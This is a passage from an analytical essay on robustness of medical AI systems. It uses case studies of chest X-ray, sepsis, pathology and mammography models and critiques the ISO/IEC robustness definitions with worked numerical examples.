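Zech and colleagues ranked their test chest X-rays only by the pneumonia rate at the hospital each came from, and this ranking predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A neural network can easily use the same shortcut, since one they trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both the NIH and Mount Sinai.

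To test whether this was the cause, they built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and chose what share had pneumonia. When the share was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data (P = 0.88). When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on the pooled test data but not in Indiana. This experiment isolates one cause, but it uses a mix of patients that neither hospital has.

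The comparisons between real hospitals have the opposite weakness, because several things differ at once. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH's 47, and most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines. The labels were also produced differently. In Indiana, people assigned them after reading the radiologists' reports, while the other two collections each used a different language program. Any of these differences could account for part of a drop. For a product that reads chest X-rays in American hospitals, all of them would be inside the domain of use.

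### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 as part of its electronic health record software, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62–0.64), at least 0.13 lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had claimed in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients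 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

However, the two sides had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Both the hospital and the definition of sepsis changed, so it is unclear how many of the 13 points were due to the move to Michigan.

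Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. In a later Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A model that is accurate mainly after doctors have acted could have a stable AUC across hospitals and still fail to warn them in time.

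Its AUC also varied, from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of version 1, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis is presumably harder to distinguish in sicker patients, because many of them have abnormal test results whether or not they have it.

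Epic released version 2, a different type of model, in 2022. Each hospital adapts it to its own past patients before switching it on. Epic also replaced the billing codes. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 learns from Sepsis-3, a clinical consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still had version 1.

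In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 at four American health systems from the day it went live, over 227,091 patient encounters. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Site | AUC (95% interval) | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Encounters with sepsis | PPV |
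|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan** | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 14 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
| **Oregon** | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 29 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| **Emory** | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 37 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| **MetroHealth** | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 35 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

Version 2 of Epic's model performed better than version 1 at all four sites. Whether it is robust depends on which AUC is the reference. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and the worst site was 1 point (0.01) below that range, so the model passes if the tolerance is 5 points. If the reference is MetroHealth's 0.92, the model fails with the same tolerance at Michigan, where the AUC was 10 points lower, and at Oregon, where it was 7 points lower. All four sites are within the domain of use, since Epic sells the model for adult patients in hospitals like these.

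The AUC also does not reflect differences in threshold and PPV, which matter to staff. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis is rarer among its patients. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon and MetroHealth's specificity stayed the same, its PPV would be about 51%.

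Wong and colleagues suggest several causes for the variation. Version 2 seems to be better at recognizing infections that patients arrive with than infections they catch in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The Michigan and Oregon patients also came only from large referral centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

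Another cause is a restriction that Epic placed on the model. During a patient's first hour, its scores are unreliable unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. That removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. Counting these patients as missed lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. They fall outside the conditions in which Epic vouches for the model, although they are in the hospital with sepsis.

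Doctors were already seeing the alerts during the study, so the alerts could have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis. A test on old records would not have this weakness. Under the researchers' criteria, a patient has sepsis only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, making the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch to version 2, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely. But the criteria also miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated, so the study cannot show how often the model and the doctors both missed it.

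### Tissue slides from other laboratories

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. Laboratories stain these slices pink and purple and increasingly scan them, and the shades vary with the staining recipe and the scanner. Many new systems for reading the images build on foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge collections of unlabelled images. Developers then need only a modest number of labelled slides to train a classifier for a particular disease.

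Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested six foundation models and one older type of network on 14 kinds of tumour, mostly sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) and growths that resemble them. They trained the classifiers on slides from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England, then tested them on 280 slides stained in the same laboratory and 813 stained across 74 institutions. Accuracy is the average over the 14 diagnoses.

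| Model | Same laboratory | 74 institutions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virchow** | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 points |
| **TITAN** | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 points |
| **PRISM** | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 points |
| **UNI-v2** | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 points |
| **CONCH-v1.5** | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 points |
| **Path Foundation** | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 points |
| **ResNet50 (older type)** | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 points |

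All seven models fail with a tolerance of 5 points, and four would pass with a tolerance of 10. Every drop was statistically significant (P ≤ 0.006). Performance also differed greatly between diagnoses, which the averages don't show. The models recognized synovial sarcoma about as well as before, but did badly on nodular fasciitis, a harmless growth that can look like cancer. The slides from other laboratories came from the orthopaedic hospital's own archive, so the domain of use would include them even for a system meant only for that hospital.

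Staining seems the most likely cause, because the researchers scanned both sets of slides on the same brand of scanner, but the patients also differed, and a specialist hospital may receive harder cases from elsewhere. A fairer comparison would use the same tumour in different stains. Chai and colleagues cut 30 neighbouring slices from one tumour of each kind, sent them to 30 hospital laboratories, and scanned the results on three devices. They compared the colours and the models' internal features, and found that colours clustered mainly by scanner, not by laboratory.

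In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how the scanner affects accuracy. They scanned the same slides on three devices, trained one classifier on each set of scans, and tested all the classifiers on images from a single device. UNI-v2 and TITAN did well whichever scanner had produced the training images. Virchow, one of the two best models in the comparison of laboratories, lost accuracy noticeably when the training and test images came from different scanners, so a model can evidently be robust to one change in colour but not to another.

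Adding 121 slides from outside laboratories to the training data significantly raised accuracy on the 74 institutions' slides for UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and the older network. For Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, the improvement could have been due to chance. Three models also became slightly worse on the home laboratory's slides. The gap between their results on home and outside slides therefore shrank partly because of this decline, which doesn't help patients, and not only because they improved on outside slides.

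One reason for the drops may be the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in X-rays. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten foundation models and found that the models' internal features predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on these features misclassified a cancer, the error was often traceable to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

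Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues gave 20 foundation models robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Correcting the colours and the internal features together did not eliminate the drops between hospitals. These scores describe how a model represents images, so they are not comparable with a tolerance for accuracy.

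### A lung cancer model that mostly maintained its performance

Some lung cancers carry a mutation in the EGFR gene, and patients who have it need a different first treatment. Genetic tests for the mutation use up tissue and can take weeks. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, trained a system called EAGLE to predict the mutation from an ordinary stained slide. They trained it on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York.

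The AUC was 0.847 on new slides from the same centre and 0.870 on 1,484 images from elsewhere. With a tolerance of 5 points, or of none, EAGLE passes. But more than half of the outside images are scans of the same 294 slides from the Mount Sinai Health System, which Campanella and colleagues scanned on up to three devices. The results for single sources are more mixed:

| Source | Images | AUC | Change from 0.847 |
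|---|---|---|---|
| **Mount Sinai, Philips scanner** | 294 | 0.870 | +2.3 points |
| **Mount Sinai, Aperio scanner** | 241 | 0.877 | +3.0 points |
| **Mount Sinai, Pramana scanner** | 259 | 0.884 | +3.7 points |
| **Public US collection (TCGA)** | 519 | 0.860 | +1.3 points |
| **Munich** | 76 | 0.808 | −3.9 points |
| **Gothenburg** | 95 | 0.772 | −7.5 points |

EAGLE did not maintain its performance in Gothenburg, and the comparison may understate the drop. Surgeons had removed the Gothenburg samples from the lung, and on such primary tumours the AUC in New York was 0.90, which would make the drop about 13 points. But 95 slides are few, and chance could explain part of the difference. The evidence on scanners is stronger, since the tissue was the same each time. The AUC hardly changed, but the scores of individual slides correlated at only 0.83 between the Philips scanner and each of the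 others. EAGLE therefore maintained its performance better than it maintained its output. The draft of Part 3 uses the term "stability" for maintaining output.

EAGLE did much worse on metastases (tumours that have spread to other organs), with an AUC of 0.75. If its domain of use includes all lung cancer samples, its AUC drops by 15 points for some of the patients it is meant for. Campanella and colleagues proposed clinical use only for primary tumours, which puts metastases outside the domain. Narrowing the domain is a legitimate remedy, as long as the laboratory can tell primary tumours from metastases before it runs the software.

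They then ran a silent trial, in which EAGLE read new slides as they came in but its results did not influence treatment. Over four months and 197 primary tumours, the AUC was 0.890, compared with 0.896 on an earlier group from the same centre. With the most cautious of the thresholds the researchers had fixed beforehand, staff could have skipped 18% of rapid genetic tests, and 97.1% of negative results would have been correct (95% interval 94.1–99.3%).

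The trial avoids the main weakness of the sepsis study, because every tumour also had full genetic sequencing and no doctor's decision depended on EAGLE. But it covers only a short period at the centre that supplied the training data, so it provides little evidence of how well EAGLE performs in Gothenburg.

Performance also held in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, where the task was to outline tumours. The paper measures success by the Dice score, which is 100% if the software's outline and the correct one coincide and 0% if they do not overlap. The average score ranged from 82.9% to 84.6% across five scanners and stayed above 83% in four outside collections. Changes of scanner and laboratory therefore do not always cause a large drop in performance.

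### Performance after deployment

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), found that a threshold that works on old images can be wrong for new ones. It tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Specificity was 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the reader. The researchers had allowed the system to be up to 5 percentage points worse than the reader. This tolerance is relative to a person's performance, which makes it closer to the floor reading of robustness.

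They then installed the system at 12 sites, where it processed 9,266 new cases without affecting care. The distribution had shifted, and the threshold needed recalibrating. Both phases involved NHS screening, which is within the system's domain of use. An evaluator who keeps the threshold fixed would have reason to doubt that the system maintains its performance, but one who treats recalibration as part of the system could judge it more favourably.

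The 9,266 new cases were not enough to establish the system's sensitivity at the 12 sites. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women on the old mammograms, and at that rate it would detect only about 86 in the new cases. Some cancers are found only years after a normal mammogram, so the researchers followed the women in the retrospective phase for 39 months. Measuring sensitivity at the 12 sites would require a similar follow-up.

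An AI system's performance can change with the mammography machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports this result and notes that most earlier studies had tested an algorithm at one site with one manufacturer's device. A screening service that replaces its machines therefore can't rely on the old test results.

Performance also depends on how a clinic uses the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares how often screening services called women back for further tests with and without AI. Recalls fell by 20% with AI in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to the threshold and to how clinics resolve disagreements between the software and the radiologists, not to the algorithm. A hospital that tests only the algorithm will miss this variation.

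Performance can also drop with time alone. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. This 9-point drop fails the tolerance, although the disease and the type of image were the same. The paper considers vaccination, age, sex and disease severity as possible causes, but their effects are difficult to separate because all of them can change during a pandemic.

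In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization. The performance shown in validation did not remain stable in any of them. Calibration drifted consistently, often before other changes became detectable. This drift happened inside the domain of use, since the systems were doing the work they had been installed to do. A tolerance on AUC alone could easily miss this drift, because AUC does not reflect calibration. A hospital would need a second tolerance for calibration, such as a limit on the difference between predicted and observed cases.

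To check either tolerance, the hospital also has to know which patients had the disease. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as mostly manual and reactive, based on informal user feedback, audits of past cases and reports of harm. These methods often need correct answers that nobody has recorded. If a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, the record shows that they agreed, and the error may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms.

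## Where do the definitions fall short for clinical use?

A system can meet the ISO/IEC definition of robustness and still become less useful to patients, or even harmful. Defenders of the definition can reply to most objections of this kind that whoever applies it is free to choose the metric, the domain of use and the tolerance, so a careful hospital would choose ones that expose the problem. This reply works better against some objections than others.

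### Stable metrics can hide changed consequences

Suppose a pneumonia network has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. A hospital moves it from the emergency department, where 20% of patients have pneumonia, to a general clinic, where 2% do. As in the earlier screening example, assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The results for 1,000 patients in each place are:

| | Emergency department | General clinic |
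|---|---|---|
| **Sick patients flagged** | 180 | 18 |
| **Sick patients missed** | 20 | 2 |
| **Healthy patients flagged** | 80 | 98 |
| **Healthy patients not flagged** | 720 | 882 |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 90% |
| **PPV** | 69% | 16% |

Performance does not drop when measured by sensitivity, specificity or accuracy. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of sick and healthy patients, so if both are 90%, accuracy is 90% at any prevalence. But about two in three flagged patients are actually sick in the emergency department, compared with only about one in six in the clinic.

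Whether this matters depends on how bad each type of error is. Count the harm of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, as 1 and the harm of a missed case as $c$. Assume for simplicity that without the network nobody would receive treatment. The network is then worth using only if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes:

$$c \times \text{sick patients flagged} > \text{healthy patients flagged}$$

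This is true in the emergency department if $c$ is above 80/180, or about 0.44, and in the clinic if $c$ is above 98/18, or about 5.4. If doctors consider a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm, the network reduces total harm in the emergency department from 1,000 to 180. In the clinic it increases total harm from 100 to 108, even though none of the three metrics has changed.

Accuracy can also hide a change in the type of error. Suppose the emergency department replaces its scanner, and the network now misses 60 sick patients instead of 20 but raises 40 false alarms instead of 80. It still makes 100 errors, so accuracy stays at 90%. If one missed case does as much harm as five false alarms, total harm rises from the equivalent of 180 false alarms to 340.

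Calibration can also fail unnoticed. In the earlier example of prevalence shift, the AUC stays the same, but a score that means a 50% risk in the emergency department means only about a 7.5% risk in the clinic.

The hospital could choose a better metric, but ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 of the robustness series would still allow sensitivity. The draft requires metrics that are "appropriate for the task of the system" and refers evaluators to a separate document, TS 4213, for classification. The network's task, deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, is the same in both places, and sensitivity suits it in both. Evaluators have to consider the use case and the context when they set the tolerance, but the rule on metrics mentions only the task.

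PPV would be a poor choice as the only metric because almost every system would fail. Even with 99% sensitivity and specificity, a network's PPV would fall from 96% to 67% in the same move. The vendor could fairly object that the hospital had measured how rare pneumonia is in the clinic, which it could have looked up. The hospital would learn more by calculating the expected harm at its own prevalence, with a value of $c$ that its doctors have agreed on. The definition allows this, but it also allows a vendor to report only accuracy.

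### Averages can hide groups

Performance can also stay the same on average while it collapses for some patients. Suppose a hospital tests its network on 1,000 patients with pneumonia before and after a software update:

| | Sick patients | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger group** | 900 | 90% | 92% | 90 | 72 |
| **Smaller group** | 100 | 90% | 72% | 10 | 28 |
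| **All** | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 100 | 100 |

Overall sensitivity is 90% both times, but the network now misses almost three times as many patients in the smaller group. The mix of patients has not changed, so this problem differs from the change in the share of women described in the section on OOD data.

A tolerance makes the problem worse. Let $w$ be the smaller group's share of the sick patients, $t$ the tolerance for overall sensitivity, and $g$ the gain in the larger group. The largest drop that the smaller group can suffer before the overall drop exceeds the tolerance is

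$$\frac{t + (1 - w)\,g}{w}$$

If the smaller group makes up 10% of sick patients ($w = 0.1$), the tolerance is 5 points and sensitivity in the larger group does not change, sensitivity in the smaller group could fall by 50 points, from 90% to 40%, and the network would still count as robust. If the smaller group made up only 5% of sick patients, the network could miss every sick patient in it and still count as robust.

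The network in the table misses 100 patients both before and after the update, so a hospital with a similar mix of patients might accept that the update did no net harm. But if 80% of another hospital's sick patients belong to the table's smaller group, overall sensitivity there falls from 90% to 76%, and the vendor's test result, though correct, would be of little use to that hospital.

The draft of Part 3 handles this problem better. It requires evaluators to compare the robustness "in each part of the domain" with a threshold for that part, so the smaller group would fail if the evaluator treated it as a part. But the evaluator decides whether to divide the domain. Under ISO/IEC's wording, evaluators "may" break an assessment down into regions, and if they do, they must justify the breakdown so that it does not skew the result. They do not have to justify leaving the domain whole, so a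 developer who reports one average for all patients has less to explain than one who reports results for ten groups.

Testing many groups can produce imprecise estimates and false warnings. If the test data include only 25 sick patients from the smaller group and the network finds 18 of them, its sensitivity is 72%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 86%. At the upper end, the drop would be 4 points, which is within the tolerance. If an evaluator tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% risk of a false warning, the chance of at least one false warning is about 64%. These problems are reasons to choose the groups before the test and to collect enough patients from each, but they do not justify relying on the average.

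### Maintained performance may be poor performance

The definition does not require a minimum level of performance. Under the tolerance reading, model B in the earlier example was robust even though it made more mistakes than model A on both typical and atypical patients.

SC 42's remark about operation as the developers intended suggests a minimum level of performance, and the European Defence Agency (EDA) includes it in the definition it cites from ISO/IEC 22989. But that minimum is whatever the developers intended. If they intended a sensitivity of 60%, a network that finds 60% of pneumonia cases everywhere is robust, whether or not that is good enough for patients.

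Defenders of the definitions can reply that robustness is only one property among several. The introduction to TR 24029-1 lists accuracy and safety separately from robustness, so a hospital can reject a network for poor accuracy even if it is perfectly robust. This is a good reply, because engineers sometimes need to describe a system that is consistently mediocre, and a definition of robustness that also required high accuracy would make that hard.

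The danger is that a hospital manager who reads "robust" in a brochure will probably take it as praise. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) points out that one European checklist makes robustness one of three core components of trustworthy AI, and that a healthcare guideline gives it the same status as fairness and explainability.

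A performance floor would exclude the worst systems, but it would still not measure clinical benefit, which depends on what happens without the system. Suppose a radiologist finds 170 of 200 patients with pneumonia and misses 30. Network J finds 180 of the 200, including all 170 that the radiologist finds. Network K finds only 120, but these include 25 of the 30 that the radiologist misses. If the radiologist recognizes pneumonia whenever a network points to it, the radiologist and J together find 180 patients, and the radiologist and K find 195. K's sensitivity is 60% and J's is 90%, so a floor of 85% would reject the network that helps more patients. (The example ignores false alarms, which could reverse the conclusion if K raised many more of them.)

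A hospital can reach this result only by comparing care with and without the network. No choice of tolerance or domain would show it, and judging by sensitivity would lead to the opposite conclusion. The user could define "performance" as the number of additional patients found, but few engineers would consider that a property of the network.

### "Any circumstances" does not name any

Balendran and colleagues studied what medical researchers mean when they call a model robust. On 1 March 2023 they searched PubMed, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore. They also checked the first 200 results from Google Scholar and papers from relevant conferences. They looked for models that support a diagnosis, a prognosis or a choice of treatment, and excluded papers that used "robust" without a clear meaning. The database search returned 8,585 records, and the final sample contained 274.

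A paper can test several models against several problems, so the team counted combinations of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and type of robustness. They found 526 and sorted them into eight concepts of robustness. The most common concept was robustness to input perturbations and alterations, with 142 combinations (27%), and the least common was robustness to imbalanced data, with 15 (3%).

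The emphasis depended on the type of data. Label noise accounted for 23% of the combinations that used images, and adversarial attacks for 22%. Missing data accounted for 20% of those that used clinical data such as patient records. Feature extraction and selection accounted for 33% of those that used measurements extracted from images by software. So when two medical researchers call their models robust, one may mean that the model withstands tampered images and the other that it still works when a blood test is missing.

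SC 42's draft of Part 3 covers some of these concepts much better than others:

| Concept | Example from the review | Coverage in the draft of Part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Input perturbations and alterations** | Blur, rotation or compression of an image | Detailed, with tests |
| **Missing data** | Some of a patient's measurements are unavailable | Listed as something developers can describe, without a test |
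| **Label noise** | Treatment decisions serve as labels instead of diagnoses | None |
| **Imbalanced data** | Only 11% of COVID-19 patients in the data died | A remark on cross-validation |
| **Feature extraction and selection** | Measurements change with the contrast of an ultrasound image | Indirect, through analysis of which inputs influence the output |
| **Model specification and learning** | Results depend on the settings used in training | Partial, through repeated training on resampled data |
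| **External data and domain shift** | Different scanners, age groups or types of admission | Detailed, with tests |
| **Adversarial attacks** | Someone alters a diagnostic image on purpose | Detailed, with tests |

Some of the gaps are reasonable because the definition is about the finished system. Imbalanced training data and the choice of training settings affect how developers build a network, but they are not conditions under which the finished system operates in a hospital.

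Label noise is harder to leave out, because it also affects the test data. Suppose a network is right about 95% of patients at both of two hospitals, but 1% of the labels are wrong at the first and 5% at the second. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the network's mistakes, its measured accuracy at the first hospital is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 94.1\%$$

and at the second

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 90.5\%$$

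The evaluator would report a drop of 3.6 points although the network performs equally well in both places. With a tolerance of 3 points, the network would fail because of errors in the labels. Such differences in label quality are likely in practice. Balendran and colleagues describe labels that come from disagreeing experts, from records of what doctors prescribed, and from software that reads radiology reports.

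For hospitals, the most serious gap in the definitions is missing data, because values are missing from patient records every day, often for a reason. Doctors order blood tests when they are worried, so a patient without a result is often healthier than one with a result. A network can learn to treat a missing result as a sign of lower risk. At a hospital whose laboratory closes at night, it would then underestimate the risk of patients who arrive while the laboratory is closed. Deleting results at random from the test data would not reveal this problem, because randomly missing values do not carry the same information. Some studies in the review tested values that were not missing at random, but the draft has no equivalent test.

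SC 42 would reply that no list could cover every industry. The draft states that an exhaustive list is impossible because the relevant conditions depend on the use case, and it requires developers to identify and document the risks for their own system. Medicine offers a good argument for this view. Balendran and colleagues recall that clinical trials of thalidomide did not reveal its harm to newborns, and that the scandal led to the permanent monitoring of drugs on the market. Similarly, some of the conditions that matter for an AI system will appear only after it is in use.

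Even an incomplete list can be useful. Balendran and colleagues needed only eight headings for their whole sample, so a developer of medical software could be asked to address each one. But the share of studies under each heading is a poor guide to what the developer should test first, because it reflects what researchers study rather than what goes wrong in hospitals. For example, lung medicine was the most common specialty, which Balendran and colleagues attribute partly to a public collection of 108,948 chest X-rays. They also note that patients and doctors do not encounter adversarial attacks in real clinical settings. Because they searched mainly for "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", they may have missed studies that used words like "stability" or "resilience". Their search was also too early to include studies of medical foundation models.

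### Sometimes the output should change

An AI system's answer should sometimes change, as in the earlier example of a patient who develops pneumonia between two X-rays, but many robustness tests count every changed answer as a failure.

This causes particular trouble with large language models, which can answer questions about a written description of a patient. If the description is of a 30-year-old man with pain in the lower right abdomen, appendicitis is a likely answer. If an evaluator changes "man" to "woman", a doctor would also consider an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can be fatal, and would order a pregnancy test. A model that gave the same answer for both patients would be stable but dangerous. If the patient had a simple broken wrist instead, the same change should not affect the diagnosis, and a new answer would suggest bias.

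In an invented example, an evaluator alters one detail in each of 1,000 patient descriptions. Doctors decide that the answer should stay the same in 700 cases and change in 300. Two models answered every original question correctly.

| | Wrongly changed (of 700) | Correctly changed (of 300) | Failures if every change counts as an error | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model L** | 0 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
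| **Model M** | 35 | 270 | 30.5% | 6.5% |

Model L never changes its answer, so it gets a perfect stability score even though it is wrong about 300 patients. Model M fails 305 stability tests, but in 270 of them changing the answer was correct.

One test shows how evaluators can end up rewarding unchanged answers. In *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on MedGuard, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions they had built. To test robustness, they reworded questions in everyday language, introduced errors, or translated them into Chinese and Spanish. These changes don't alter the patient's condition, so the correct answer should stay the same. GPT-4's score fell most on the Chinese and colloquial versions, while its changes on the Spanish versions and those with errors were not significant.

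For their questions on equity, Yang and colleagues instead counted a model's answers as correct if they were consistent across sex, race or ethnicity. The average score for racial equity was only 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.3. The models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. But whatever the model, the rule accepts the same wrong answer for every group and marks a model wrong for taking account of a relevant difference. The benchmark includes tasks such as predicting mortality, where a patient's sex can legitimately matter.

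The second weakness may have affected few of the questions. Medical experts checked all of them, and the physicians who answered a sample did much better on equity than the models. If sex or race had mattered to most of the answers, the physicians should have changed theirs and lost points. The rule is defensible for carefully chosen questions, but an evaluator who applied it to arbitrary patient records would penalize answers that correctly change with a patient's sex or race.

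Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, examined whether robustness tests reflect clinical practice. They searched for studies from January 2023 to 23 September 2025, found 9,440 records and kept 33 studies. Two physicians then judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly ask a model the test question during routine work. Incorrect information did not make a question implausible, because real records contain mistakes.

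Only 11 of the 33 studies (33%) were plausible by this standard. Three, including MedGuard, mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 were implausible. Of those 19, 15 used intentional misrepresentation, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right or hiding instructions in an image. Three used material that would never occur in a clinic's workflow, such as text with a placeholder in place of the important medical terms. One changed a basic attribute of the patient by swapping the sex in the description without any clinical reason. Involving experts did not guarantee a realistic test, since only 8 of the 19 studies that reported doing so were plausible.

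However, a test can be unrealistic and still have a clear correct answer. No doctor would need to swap the sex in a record of a broken wrist, but doing so is a good way to look for bias because everything else stays the same. Chang and colleagues praise studies that altered secondary symptoms or laboratory values in realistic ways. These alterations need the most care because they can change the correct answer, and a realistic test with the wrong expected answer is worse than an artificial test with the right one. For example, adding a mild cough to a description of migraine should not change the diagnosis, but adding a fever and a stiff neck should, because they suggest meningitis.

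Chang and colleagues also found that almost all of the studies tested isolated questions, although doctors revise a diagnosis repeatedly as results come in. A model that helps them over several days has to change its answer when the evidence changes and keep it when only the wording changes. Measuring stability tests only the second of these abilities. The review covers a small, recent literature, about half of it preprints, but this gap is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, because isolated questions are much easier to test.

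The draft of Part 3 lets evaluators expect a changed output, but "only within a given limit". This sets a maximum for the change but no minimum, so it is not enough when a patient's case is altered to include signs of meningitis and the output needs to change. The draft's example of adding a positive phrase to a text comes closer, since it tests whether the output moves in the right direction. A medical evaluator could use the same method, but a doctor would have to decide the expected answer for each altered case. The tests would then lose one of their main advantages, which is that they do not need correct answers.

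### Harm also depends on doctors and workflow

A diagnostic network affects patients mainly through what doctors and nurses do with its output. Let $s$ be the network's sensitivity, $a$ the share of flagged sick patients whom doctors treat, and $b$ the share of unflagged sick patients whom doctors treat anyway, because they notice the illness themselves. The share of all sick patients who receive treatment is then

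$$s\,a + (1 - s)\,b$$

With invented figures, a hospital could find itself in any of these situations:

| | Sensitivity ($s$) | Flagged patients treated ($a$) | Unflagged patients treated ($b$) | Sick patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 90% | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| **The network gets worse** | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| **Doctors stop checking unflagged patients** | 90% | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
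| **Doctors ignore many of the flags** | 90% | 70% | 60% | 69% |

With a tolerance of 5 points for sensitivity, the network fails only when it gets worse. That is the least harmful of the three changes, because attentive doctors catch many of the patients it misses. The greatest loss occurs when doctors ignore flags. They might well ignore them in the general clinic, where more than five flags are wrong for every one that is right. The fall in PPV would then reduce the number of sick patients who receive treatment, even though the network still finds the same share of them.

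The different recall rates of the Danish and Spanish mammography programmes, described in the previous section, are some evidence that workflow matters. But the number of recalls is only an indirect measure of harm, and comparing two programmes cannot separate the effect of the doctors' behaviour from that of the threshold.

*AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* (Gilbert, Gacad and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader but less direct source. This umbrella review combines 22 reviews, covering about 700 studies, of what helps or hinders clinics in adopting AI. Obstacles included software that fitted poorly into clinical work, staff who knew little about AI, lack of time and limited evidence of clinical impact. Training, technical support and evidence of benefit at the clinic itself helped. The relevant factors also included robustness, trust, accountability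 and model maintenance.

Gilbert and colleagues' review shows that clinics have many problems with AI that a more robust network would not solve. Because it studied adoption rather than patients' outcomes, it cannot show how much harm follows if doctors trust a system too much or too little. The 22 reviews it covered also varied in quality. Nine met every criterion on the team's checklist, but four met half or fewer.

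A hospital would need an experiment in which researchers show doctors the network's output before and after it changes, and record what the doctors do. Balendran and colleagues note that developers usually do not assess medical AI under real working conditions. Chang and colleagues recommend watching clinicians use language models in a realistic workflow and running simulations that put no patients at risk. Until such studies are common, a hospital can measure $s$ from a test set but mostly has to guess $a$ and $b$.

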